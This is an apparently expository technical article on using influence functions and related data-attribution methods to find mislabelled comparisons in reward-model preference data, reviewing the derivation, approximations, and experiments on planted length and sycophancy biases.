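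$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell_k(\theta)$$

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

The minimum moves as $\varepsilon$ grows, but this equation has to keep holding. Differentiating it at $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how fast the parameters move:

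$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k(\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$, which is the influence score:

$$I_k = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*)$$

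The gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ is the direction in which the loss on comparison $k$ rises fastest, and training on that comparison moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the equivalent for the validation loss. Ignoring the Hessian, if the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, and the minus sign in the formula makes the score negative, meaning the comparison is helpful. If they point in opposite directions, a step that lowers the loss on the comparison raises the validation loss, and the score is positive. Removing the comparison corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that the validation loss would change by $-I_k/n$.

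### A reward model with two features

Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features, correctness and length, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $\theta$. Let $d$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The margin is then $\theta\cdot d$. As the margin grows, the Bradley-Terry loss falls at a rate of $1-\sigma(\theta\cdot d)$, and the gradient of the margin is simply $d$, so

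$$\nabla \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(\theta\cdot d)\big)\, d$$

The vector $d$ records which features the label favours. The factor in front measures how much the label surprises the model.

If $\theta = (1, 0.5)$, the model already gives weight to correctness and, to a lesser extent, length. Suppose an annotator picks a wrong, long answer over a correct, short one, so $d = (-1, 2)$. The margin is $-1 + 1 = 0$, the surprise factor is 0.5 and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$. A training step moves against the gradient, so it lowers the weight on correctness and raises the weight on length.

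Now suppose the trusted validation set consists of one comparison in which the chosen response is more correct and shorter, with features $(1, -1)$. Its margin is 0.5, its surprise factor is 0.38 and its gradient is $(-0.38, 0.38)$. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the score is minus the dot product of the two gradients:

$$-\big[(-0.38)(0.5) + (0.38)(-1)\big] \approx +0.57$$

The score marks the bad label as harmful, as expected. A training step of size 0.1 on that label confirms this by changing the weights to $(0.95, 0.6)$ and raising the validation loss from 0.474 to 0.533. This increase of 0.059 is close to the predicted 0.057.

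If the validation comparison is instead one where the responses are equally correct and the longer one won, its features are $(0, 1)$, its gradient is $(0, -0.38)$, and the score becomes about −0.38. The same wrong label now looks helpful because it teaches the model to reward length, which helps it predict this validation comparison.

So the validation set defines what counts as an error, with real data as well. When Min and colleagues looked for planted length bias using a validation set of comparisons that longer responses had won, their AUC was 0.20, far worse than guessing.

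Reversing a label also reverses the direction of its gradient. So whenever a comparison's score isn't zero, one of its two possible labels is scored as harmful, even if the choice is purely a matter of taste. If the validation labels come from people who like everyday language, a nurse's considered preference for the technical explanation of vaccines will tend to get a positive (harmful) score. An auditor can't treat a positive score as proof that a label is a mistake, just as being outvoted by other annotators doesn't prove it.

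### What the inverse Hessian corrects for

Using the identity matrix assumes that all parameters are equally easy to move. In reality the rest of the training data holds some of them firmly in place and leaves others loose. For the linear reward model, the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(\Delta_i)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

so curvature is high along features that differ a lot between the responses in a comparison. Suppose length differences are typically twice as large as correctness differences, and the two are uncorrelated. Curvature grows with the square of the difference, so it might be 0.4 for length and 0.1 for correctness. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides each part of the gradient by its own curvature. The table gives the bad label's score before and after this correction.

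| Validation comparison | Chosen response is | Score with $H$ as the identity | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | more correct, shorter | +0.57 | +2.83 |
| (1, 0) | more correct, equally long | +0.13 | +1.34 |
| (0, 1) | equally correct, longer | −0.38 | −0.94 |

The correction raises correctness's share of the first score from one third to two thirds, with length making up the rest. The dataset contains plenty of other evidence about length, so one bad label hardly shifts the weight on length, while the weight on correctness is easier to move. If the two features were correlated, the Hessian would also have off-diagonal entries, and the correction would account for a shift in one weight offsetting a shift in the other.

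Another way to understand the inverse Hessian is to follow training over time. Each time the comparison comes up, it shifts the parameters slightly. The other comparisons then move them back, more strongly where curvature is higher. The inverse Hessian gives the point at which these two effects balance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, tracking these shifts through a long enough training run leads to the influence formula, even when the loss isn't convex.

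In a real reward model the features are not explicit, and the difference between the gradients of the two responses' scores takes the place of $d$:

$$\nabla \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent for DPO, with the log-probabilities of the two responses in place of their scores.

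### Making the formula affordable

Min and colleagues built their reward model from Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. That still left 42 million trainable parameters. The Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and fill seven petabytes, so every practical method avoids constructing it in full.

**Gradient similarity** replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as in the first half of the worked example. It needs only one gradient per comparison and a dot product. Some versions also divide each gradient by its length so that a few very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. For preference data, this also cancels the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so the score no longer depends on how unlikely the label was under the model.

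Even without that division, gradient similarity can miss wrong labels that the model has memorised. If training has raised the margin on a wrong label to 4, its surprise factor is 0.018, down from 0.5 at a margin of zero. The label's gradient is now tiny, and so is its score, although training on it may have harmed the model earlier.

**TracIn**, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this by adding up gradient similarities over several checkpoints saved during training:

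$$I_k^{\text{TracIn}} = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_k(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $t$. (The minus sign keeps positive scores harmful; the original has the opposite sign.) The reasoning is that one step on comparison $k$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell_k$, which changes the validation loss by that amount times the validation gradient. A memorised label still scores highly at the early checkpoints. What TracIn leaves out is everything that happens to the change afterwards, since later steps may undo it or amplify it.

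**Conjugate gradients** brings the curvature back without building the matrix. The trick is to solve the equation

$$(H + \lambda I)\,x = \nabla L_{\text{val}}$$

for $x$ by a sequence of improving guesses, and then take the dot product of $x$ with every training gradient. Each guess requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute by differentiating twice. The small constant $\lambda$, called damping, guarantees a solution if it outweighs any negative curvature. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used this method on a Bradley-Terry reward model with about 1.2 million LoRA parameters. They solved the equation separately for each of 100 validation comparisons and averaged the scores. In principle one solution for the average gradient would have been enough, because the score is linear in the validation gradient.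 They also estimated each Hessian product from a fresh batch of 20 comparisons, while the method assumes that the matrix stays the same from one guess to the next, so their scores probably contain some avoidable noise.

**DataInf** gets rid of the iteration. It approximates the Hessian by an average of simple matrices, one for each training gradient $v_i$, and then takes the average of their inverses instead of the inverse of their average. Each of those inverses has a short formula, which gives

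$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\right)$$

Substituting this into the influence formula leaves only dot products between gradients, but the average of inverses generally differs from the inverse of the average. For 1 and 9, the average of the inverses is 0.56, while the inverse of the average is 0.2. In a large model, the substitution weakens the curvature correction. Suppose every gradient has length 1, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and one direction accounts for a tenth of the gradients' total squared length. Inverting the average would give this direction 91% less weight than a direction that no training gradient uses, but DataInf gives it only 10% less. DataInf should therefore behave much like gradient similarity unless a few directions dominate.

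**K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of the curvature. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This factoring also ignores any tendency for particular inputs to occur with large gradients. A variant, EK-FAC, corrects some of the resulting errors in scale.

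### Storage and running time

Storing the gradients is a practical problem for all the methods that use dot products. One gradient from Min and colleagues' reward model takes 160 MB, so 100,000 would take 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each gradient by shuffling its 42 million entries into a fixed random order, randomly flipping signs, dividing the result into 65,536 bins and summing each bin. They use the same shuffle and flips for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of mismatched entries have random signs and mostly cancel, so the result approximates the original dot product, with a typical error of about 1/256 of the product of the two gradients' lengths. If a gradient is nearly at right angles to the validation gradient, its dot product may end up with the wrong sign, but such comparisons are of little interest to an auditor.

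Compression reduces each gradient to 256 KB and the whole collection to 24.4 GB. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. Ordinary DataInf took 28.8 hours because it can't store the gradients and has to compute them at least twice. The AUCs of the two versions differed by less than 0.01.

The 92 seconds may matter more than the hours saved because, once the training gradients are on disk, an auditor can rescore the dataset with a different validation set by computing little more than that set's own gradients. Since the choice of validation set determines which labels look wrong, it would make sense to try several, for example one for conciseness and another for factual accuracy, and see which comparisons each one flags.

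Without LoRA or compression, the computation needed rises quickly. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of valuable preference data, needed about 10 hours on one H100 GPU to score 5,000 comparisons against 3,000 validation comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter model. They call this the exact influence function, although it uses the identity matrix for the Hessian. As a shortcut, they train an auxiliary model on the validation set and measure how much lower the loss on each comparison is under that model. This works because influence is roughly mutual, so if learning from a comparison helps on the validation set, learning from the validation set should help on that comparison. On a smaller model, the shortcut's scores correlated at 0.77 with the gradient-based ones. Scoring the 5,000 comparisons with the shortcut and a score based on the DPO margin took about five minutes, plus the time to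 train the auxiliary model.

### Assumptions that neural networks violate

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. This is realistic for a linear reward and ordinary data, because the Bradley-Terry loss is then convex, but not for neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss surfaces of neural networks often have flat or downward-curving directions and that developers rarely train the networks to convergence. Damping makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes what the score estimates.

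According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, influence functions in neural networks approximate the "proximal Bregman response function". Roughly, this function describes how the trained model would change if an item were given extra weight, while staying close to its present parameters and predictions. It doesn't directly predict the result of retraining from scratch. An auditor can still use it to choose which comparisons to review, because a comparison that pulls the current reward model away from the trusted labels is worth rechecking whatever retraining would do. But an auditor who wants to claim that deleting the comparison will improve the next reward model needs a prediction about retraining.

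That prediction is hard to test on a single comparison. In the two-feature example, with 10,000 training comparisons, removing the bad label would lower the validation loss by 2.83/10,000, or about 0.0003. A different random starting point or data order could easily change a neural network's loss by more than that. Hong and colleagues credit Mlodozeniec and colleagues with showing that much of the apparent error in leave-one-out tests comes from this randomness. A poor match with a single retraining run is therefore weak evidence against a method.

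Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which don't necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour. This objection is weaker for reward models than for chatbots, because a reward model's only behaviour is its scores, and the validation loss depends directly on them. It becomes stronger again when a policy is optimised against those scores, because a low validation loss doesn't rule out reward hacking.

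### How well do the scores predict retraining?

Most recent tests avoid the noise problem by removing many items at once. Researchers delete a random subset of the training data, retrain, and compare the actual change in loss with the sum of the deleted items' predicted effects. The correlation between the two over many subsets is the linear datamodelling score, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing.

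Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found in *MAGIC* that existing methods fall far short of what is possible. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B with LoRA, removed random 1% subsets of the training data and predicted the loss on test questions. EK-FAC and TRAK, another approximation that uses compressed gradients, did no better than guessing, while their method, MAGIC, scored 0.97. On an image classifier, existing methods scored 0.25 and MAGIC scored 0.96.

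MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each item's weight. It saves the state of training as it goes, then works backwards from the final loss through every step, recording how much each item contributed at that step and how later steps changed that effect. TracIn leaves out these later changes. Fixing the starting point and the order of the data removes random variation. The final loss must respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which may require modifying the training procedure. MAGIC's predictions also get worse as the share of deleted data grows towards 20%, because the combined effect is no longer the sum of the individual effects.

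Fixing the random choices puts the older methods at some disadvantage, since they are designed to predict the average over many possible training runs. MAGIC's scores apply to one run, and a comparison that was harmful in that run might be harmless in the next. An auditor cleaning a dataset for future use would do better to average the scores over several runs, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest for predicting typical behaviour, though each run adds computation.

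MAGIC is known for needing a lot of compute because studies have used it to trace many predictions separately, and each one takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. However, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, note that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of predictions. An auditor with one trusted validation set therefore needs only one backward pass, for the total loss on that set. For a reward model trained for four epochs, as Min and colleagues' was, this would take roughly as much compute as 12 to 20 passes through the training data, compared with about one for compressed gradients. That is practical for a LoRA reward model. The published tests of MAGIC and of the extensions by Chen and colleagues cover image classifiers and language models, so its accuracy on preference data is still an open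 question.

Among the methods that need less compute, more accurate approximations of curvature seem to improve attribution. Hong and colleagues compared the full Hessian with a series of cruder approximations, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits and about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. The closer the approximation was to the true Hessian, the better it predicted the results of retraining, with EK-FAC ahead of K-FAC. The differences shrank as training approached convergence and grew with the depth of the network. These networks are much smaller than an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but the effect of depth suggests that curvature would matter more in large models, which are deeper.

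Sindlinger and colleagues tested larger models in a different way. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction, kept the test cases that only the fully trained model got right, and checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity the weakest. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction in one case, but only 30% did in another, where an ordinary keyword search found it every time. For two of the four constructions, influence scores worked properly only when the researchers subtracted a sentence's influence on an ungrammatical version of the test case from its influence on the grammatical one. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss already contrasts two responses to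 the same prompt, and whatever the responses share partly cancels out.

Li and colleagues found much less encouraging results. They fine-tuned two chatbots on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to identify the training examples responsible for harmful answers. When 8% of the examples were harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama-2 was harmful 7.3% of the time with DataInf and 0.1% with gradient similarity, compared with 8% for picking at random. Noise alone can't explain a result as low as 0.1%, so something, possibly larger gradients, must have systematically pushed harmless examples to the top. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples put a harmful one first 98% of the time.

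Two studies tested the scores on preference data by training on the results. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by influence score and continued DPO training on each third. The comparisons with the most harmful scores raised the loss on held-out comparisons. Those with the most helpful scores lowered it at first and then raised it, while the middle third lowered it steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the comparisons with the most helpful scores lead the model to overfit. The reversal would also be expected because the formula predicts the effect of a very small change, and hundreds of training steps in the same direction add up to a larger one. The harmful end of the ranking matters most to an auditor, and the scores correctly predicted the direction of the effect there.

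Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful scores and retrained their reward model from scratch. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons. Removing the comparisons ranked most harmful by gradient similarity worked about as well as removing comparisons at random. They take this as a sign that curvature matters for finding harmful data, but they also report that the two methods' lists of the worst comparisons largely overlapped. Removing either list should then have nearly the same effect, so the difference in accuracy may well be chance.

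A linear datamodelling score for a Bradley-Terry reward model would be more informative than either experiment. Computing it would require deleting random 1% subsets from a preference dataset, training perhaps a hundred small LoRA reward models on the remaining data, and comparing their validation losses with each method's predictions. Repeating this with a few random seeds would show how much each score depends on the comparison and how much on the training run.

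## How well does attribution find flawed comparisons?

An auditor can use influence scores that imperfectly predict the results of retraining, as long as they rank flawed comparisons near the top. Min and colleagues tested this ranking by reversing labels in Anthropic-HH and checking how highly the scores ranked the altered comparisons.

### Planted bias towards long and flattering responses

In the length experiment, Min and colleagues took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons, picked a fifth of them, and made the longer response the winner every time. The longer response had often won already, so this reversed only 6.56% of all labels. In the sycophancy experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how far each response flattered or agreed with the user. The researchers reversed the label if the annotator had chosen the less sycophantic response and the two responses' scores differed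 by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of another 15,000 comparisons. These errors are fairly subtle because the researchers left labels with a wider gap unchanged.

The validation sets contained comparisons whose labels went against the planted biases. One had 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter response won, and the other had 171 in which the less sycophantic response won. The same crowdworkers labeled the validation and training data, so the validation labels were "trusted" only in the sense that nobody had altered them. The table compares influence scores with four simpler detectors.

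| Detector | What makes a label suspect | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | training on it raises the validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Self-confidence | the reward model gives the label a low probability | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | the reward model is unsure which response is better | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | the model's internal activations are unlike those for the validation set | 0.576 | 0.560 |
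| Nearest neighbours | even the closest validation comparisons have different activations | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The last two were still not much better than guessing, even though Min and colleagues tried every layer of the model and reported the one with the highest AUC.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the comparisons, picking the more helpful response in each after seeing three worked examples. At the same false positive rate, influence scores caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For sycophancy errors, they caught 14.8 points more than GPT-4o and 11.9 more than Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both judges date from 2024, and a current model might well close the 5.3-point gap.

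For length bias, a stronger baseline than any of these is to flag every comparison that the longer response won. The longer response won 57% of the comparisons in the validation split. If the training data were similar before the reversals, this rule would catch all the planted errors and flag about 61% of the unaltered labels, for an AUC of about 0.69. Length alone may therefore explain a good part of the 0.80, but it can't explain all of it, because to reach 0.80, influence scores must rank a planted win for the longer response above an unaltered one at least 67% of the time.

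### What an AUC of 0.8 means for a reviewer

A reviewer who uses influence scores to catch 80% of the planted errors would also flag 33.6% of the good labels in the length experiment and 51.1% in the sycophancy experiment. The table shows the resulting workload.

| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 984 | 626 |
| Planted errors flagged | 787 | about 500 |
| Unaltered labels flagged | 4,709 | 7,345 |
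| Comparisons to review | 5,496 | about 7,850 |
| Share of flagged labels that are planted errors | 1 in 7 | 1 in 16 |

Without a ranking, the reviewer would have to read 12,000 comparisons to find the same share of errors. Influence scores therefore save a little over half the reading in the length audit and about a third in the sycophancy audit. At two minutes per comparison, the length audit would still take 183 hours.

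Precision is higher near the top of the ranking. Average precision is the share of flagged labels that are bad, calculated each time the reviewer reaches another planted error and then averaged. It was 0.237 for length, compared with about 0.066 for a random order, and 0.121 for sycophancy, compared with 0.042. These figures probably understate the method's usefulness because the original labels also contained errors, and flagging one of those counts as a false alarm.

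### Unaltered labels

Min and colleagues then trained reward models on the original labels and looked at the 100 most suspect comparisons for each bias. Four people, including two of the study's authors, chose the more helpful response in each comparison or called a tie. They didn't know the original labels.

| Comparisons | Original label judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
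| 100 at random, length data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 at random, sycophancy data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Some of the flagged labels are plainly bad. When a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car, the annotator chose a long response about using an app to get a jump-start over a short one suggesting the manufacturer's roadside assistance. Others are closer to a matter of taste. When a user said that "God bless" was still a good sentiment, the annotator chose a warm reply agreeing with the user over a more detached one, and someone else could reasonably make the same choice.

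An auditor who reversed the 100 most suspect length labels without reading them would correct 47 and introduce 38 new errors. The scores are therefore good enough to choose which comparisons people should reread, but not to relabel automatically, even at the top of the ranking.

The comparison with random items also favours the method slightly. The validation set rewards short answers, so the flagged comparisons should mostly be ones that the longer response won, while the random sample includes many that the shorter one won. Reviewers who prefer concise answers would therefore overturn more of the flagged labels even if the scores reflected only length. A better control would be 100 random comparisons that the longer response won.

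### Fifty comparisons, if they come from the right dataset

The validation set can be small. AUC stopped improving at about 50 validation comparisons in the length experiment and about 100 in the sycophancy experiment. An expert could carefully label that many in a day or two.

The validation comparisons have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues replaced the length validation set with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response had the higher helpfulness rating, AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. The reward model's own confidence does about as well (0.616) without a validation set. The prompts in Anthropic-HH are mostly simple questions, while those in HelpSteer2 come from real ChatGPT users and range from a bare "c#" to long lists of instructions. A newer model also wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. An auditor therefore can't count on reusing one carefully checked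 validation set for every dataset.

The auditor also has to know which bias to look for. Attribution still detected planted errors when it used the whole validation split, which included wins for both shorter and longer responses, but it was less accurate than when it used only the comparisons that the shorter response had won.

### An expert and a non-expert

A second experiment tested whether a labeller could learn from influence scores to judge more like an expert. Both were simulated, and each preferred the response with the higher weighted sum of HelpSteer2's annotator ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. "Alice", the expert, gave these qualities weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. "Bob", the labeller, had five alternative sets of weights, including 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If one response is a point more correct and the other a point more verbose, Alice prefers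 the first by 1.37, while Bob with these weights prefers the second by 1.9.

In a study by Min and colleagues, Bob labelled 8,218 comparisons to train a reward model, and Alice labelled 432 for validation. They computed how much each of Bob's labels influenced the validation loss and treated the more harmful half as mistakes. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two halves by the differences in ratings, and gave Bob the classifier's weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Fifty of Alice's labels were enough for a reasonable result. The two methods based on activations made Bob's labelling worse.

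The experiment simplifies real labelling. Alice and Bob see identical ratings and differ only in how they weigh them, whereas a non-expert often fails to notice that an answer is incorrect. Bob also adopts his new weights perfectly after an analysis of all 8,218 comparisons. Min and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the experiment a proof of concept. They also assume that Bob can't see the ratings for the responses Alice labelled. With those ratings, he could estimate her four weights from her 432 choices without influence scores.

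### Retraining on corrected labels

Finding errors is useful only if correcting them improves the reward model. Min and colleagues reversed the most suspect labels in the planted-bias datasets and retrained the models. The table gives the accuracy of the length models, in percent. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of comparisons.

| Training labels | Shorter response won | Longer response won | All |
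|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| 3.28% most suspect reversed | 54.5 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| 6.56% most suspect reversed | 59.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 |
| 9.84% most suspect reversed | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 |

Reversing labels made the reward model favour shorter responses, as intended. But none of the models, including the one trained on the original labels, did better than chance overall, even after training on 15,000 comparisons, which makes the gains hard to interpret. The first column also isn't an independent test, because those comparisons were used to compute the influence scores. The sycophancy models were more accurate. Reversing 6.26% of labels raised their combined accuracy from 64% to 70%, but on only 321 comparisons, more than half of which were used to compute the scores.

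In a 2025 workshop paper, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran a cleaner test of retraining, with separate test data. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a model with 1 billion parameters. Removing the 10% most harmful comparisons raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Removing 15% left accuracy roughly unchanged.

Gradient similarity had done no better than chance at finding harmful comparisons, but it was better than the influence method at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of comparisons it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence method's top 30% left it at about 56%. Finding the comparisons a model learns most from is evidently a different task from finding wrong labels.

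The two studies' results differ in strength largely because the studies set different problems. Min and colleagues planted errors that all leaned one way and chose validation comparisons that leaned the other way. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias looked for errors already in the data, using 100 random validation comparisons that presumably contained some errors too. They also removed the original posts to save computing time, leaving only the summaries. Without the original post, a reward model lacks the information needed to assess a summary's accuracy, so a label that rewards accuracy can look arbitrary.

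Their experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If the models before and after pruning disagreed on 20% of test comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would require about 7,000 test comparisons. The weak result therefore doesn't contradict Min and colleagues' detection figures. Neither study's retraining results show a clear improvement in the reward model.

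### Reweighting a reward model's training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrained a much better reward model, with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 comparisons and repeated each run with five random seeds. They used susceptibility, a Bayesian relative of the influence score. They computed it by sampling many versions of a trained reward model with slightly different parameters. If the versions that fit a training comparison better tend to do worse on a benchmark, giving that comparison more weight should lower benchmark performance.

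The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. In its Easy split the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard split the wrong one does. They calculated a weight for each training comparison so that training with these weights should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers reversed the labels of those comparisons.

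After retraining, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 points. As in Min and colleagues' retraining, the reward model relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. Reweighting by length alone did far worse, so the scores contained information beyond length. However, the target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted the second benchmark when choosing settings.

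The worst side effect was on harmless requests that a model should answer, where accuracy on the Easy versions fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training comparisons whose labels favored a full answer over a refusal less than half as long. The method had given these comparisons an average weight of 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard. Many of the original labels were presumably right, since a full answer to a harmless question is better than a refusal, but they looked harmful because the better response was also much longer.

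This is good evidence that attribution can explain a reward model's behaviour, but computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

### Scores that depend on the model and the behaviour

Other studies have retrained policies instead of reward models. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined why, after DPO training, the language model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the difference in internal activations between complying and refusing. It then ranked 378,000 comparisons of responses from 20 language models by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched that average.

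Removing the 30,000 comparisons the probe ranked highest and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and reversing their labels cut it by 78%. The probe beat a gradient-based method and an LLM judge, except when the fewest comparisons were removed, where both did better. Once built, the probe needed 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient-based method. Goodfire suggests that the reversal result points to systematically mislabelled data. The top-ranked comparisons do include some alarming choices, but the reversal result is weak evidence of mislabelling, because reversing any large set of labels that favour compliance should make a model comply less, whether or not those labels were mistakes.

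*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 2026 post about supervised fine-tuning data, reports that probes, LLM judges and gradient-based methods all failed to beat random removal for most behaviours. In one case, fewer than 0.2% of documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from saying "Your feelings are valid". The same methods did work on bad data that the researchers had mixed in themselves. Supervised examples aren't comparisons, but these results suggest that methods that find planted errors in comparisons may still miss naturally occurring ones.

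Whether a comparison is harmful also depends on the model. In their study of valuable preference data, Zhang and colleagues found that comparisons with middling influence scores trained best, and they developed an approximation that selects such comparisons with little compute. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the selected 64% of a dataset raised its win rate against the starting model from 78% to 84%. Training on the discarded comparisons alone gave a win rate of 64%, partly because there were fewer of them. The method selected different comparisons for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. Similarly, the weights that Wang and colleagues computed on one Gemma model improved Hard accuracy by 14 to 16 points on a larger and a smaller Gemma model, but by only 3 points on a Llama model.

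Whether a label is a misclick doesn't depend on which model trains on it, so a score that changes this much between models must partly measure something other than label error. An auditor could score the data with several unrelated models and start with the comparisons that all of them flag.

Better scores would still be limited when each comparison has only one label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to labels that match the model's predictions and adjusts only those that don't. Its analysis shows that, among $n$ comparisons, the method can recover reversed labels only where the true margin is above roughly $\log n$. The Bradley-Terry model helps explain why. At a margin of $\log n$, an ordinary annotator picks the lower-scoring response about once in $n$ comparisons, so a label favoring that response is almost certainly an error. For 15,000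 comparisons, $\log n$ is 9.6. At a more typical margin of 2, 12% of ordinary annotators pick the lower-scoring response, so a single label can't show whether the annotator meant to choose it.

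## Which method finds which kind of error?

A latent-class model and an influence score can give conflicting results for the same label even when both are calculated correctly. Latent-class models score annotators using repeated labels from identified people, and an error is a departure from the inferred consensus. Attribution scores individual comparisons using a trained reward model and trusted labels, so an error is a comparison that harms performance on the validation set. Neither definition quite matches the labels that annotators would withdraw on careful review.

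A latent-class model can also rank individual labels, because Bayes' rule gives each one a probability of being wrong. The two methods can therefore be compared on the same mistake.

### Five cases

In the table, "derived" means that a result follows from the method's assumptions, and "measured" means that someone has tested it.

| Case | Latent-class model | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| One careless annotator | Low reliability score, given enough labels (derived, and measured in simulations) | Many of the wrong labels look harmful, but nothing links them to one person (derived) |
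| A good annotator's single slip | Label probably wrong if colleagues outvote it; the annotator's score barely moves (derived) | Harmful if the validation set covers whatever the slip got wrong (derived) |
| A length bias nearly everyone shares | Biased annotators look reliable (derived) | AUC of 0.80 if the validation labels favour short responses, 0.20 if they favour long ones (measured) |
| A minority with different values | Low reliability scores (derived) | Depends on whose values the validation labels reflect (derived) |
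| A wrong label on a comparison unlike any in the validation set | Label probably wrong if competent colleagues outvote it (derived) | Close to zero (derived); AUC of 0.62 with a validation set from another dataset (measured) |

If careful judgements are right 95% of the time, an annotator who pays attention half the time and otherwise flips a coin is right about 73% of the time. With 225 labels, that is easy to tell from 95%, but with a dozen the margin of error is 25 points either way. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gives an idea of how much modelling annotator reliability helps, though for a much simpler task than judging responses. In a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators and three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of the true categories and majority voting 85.4%.

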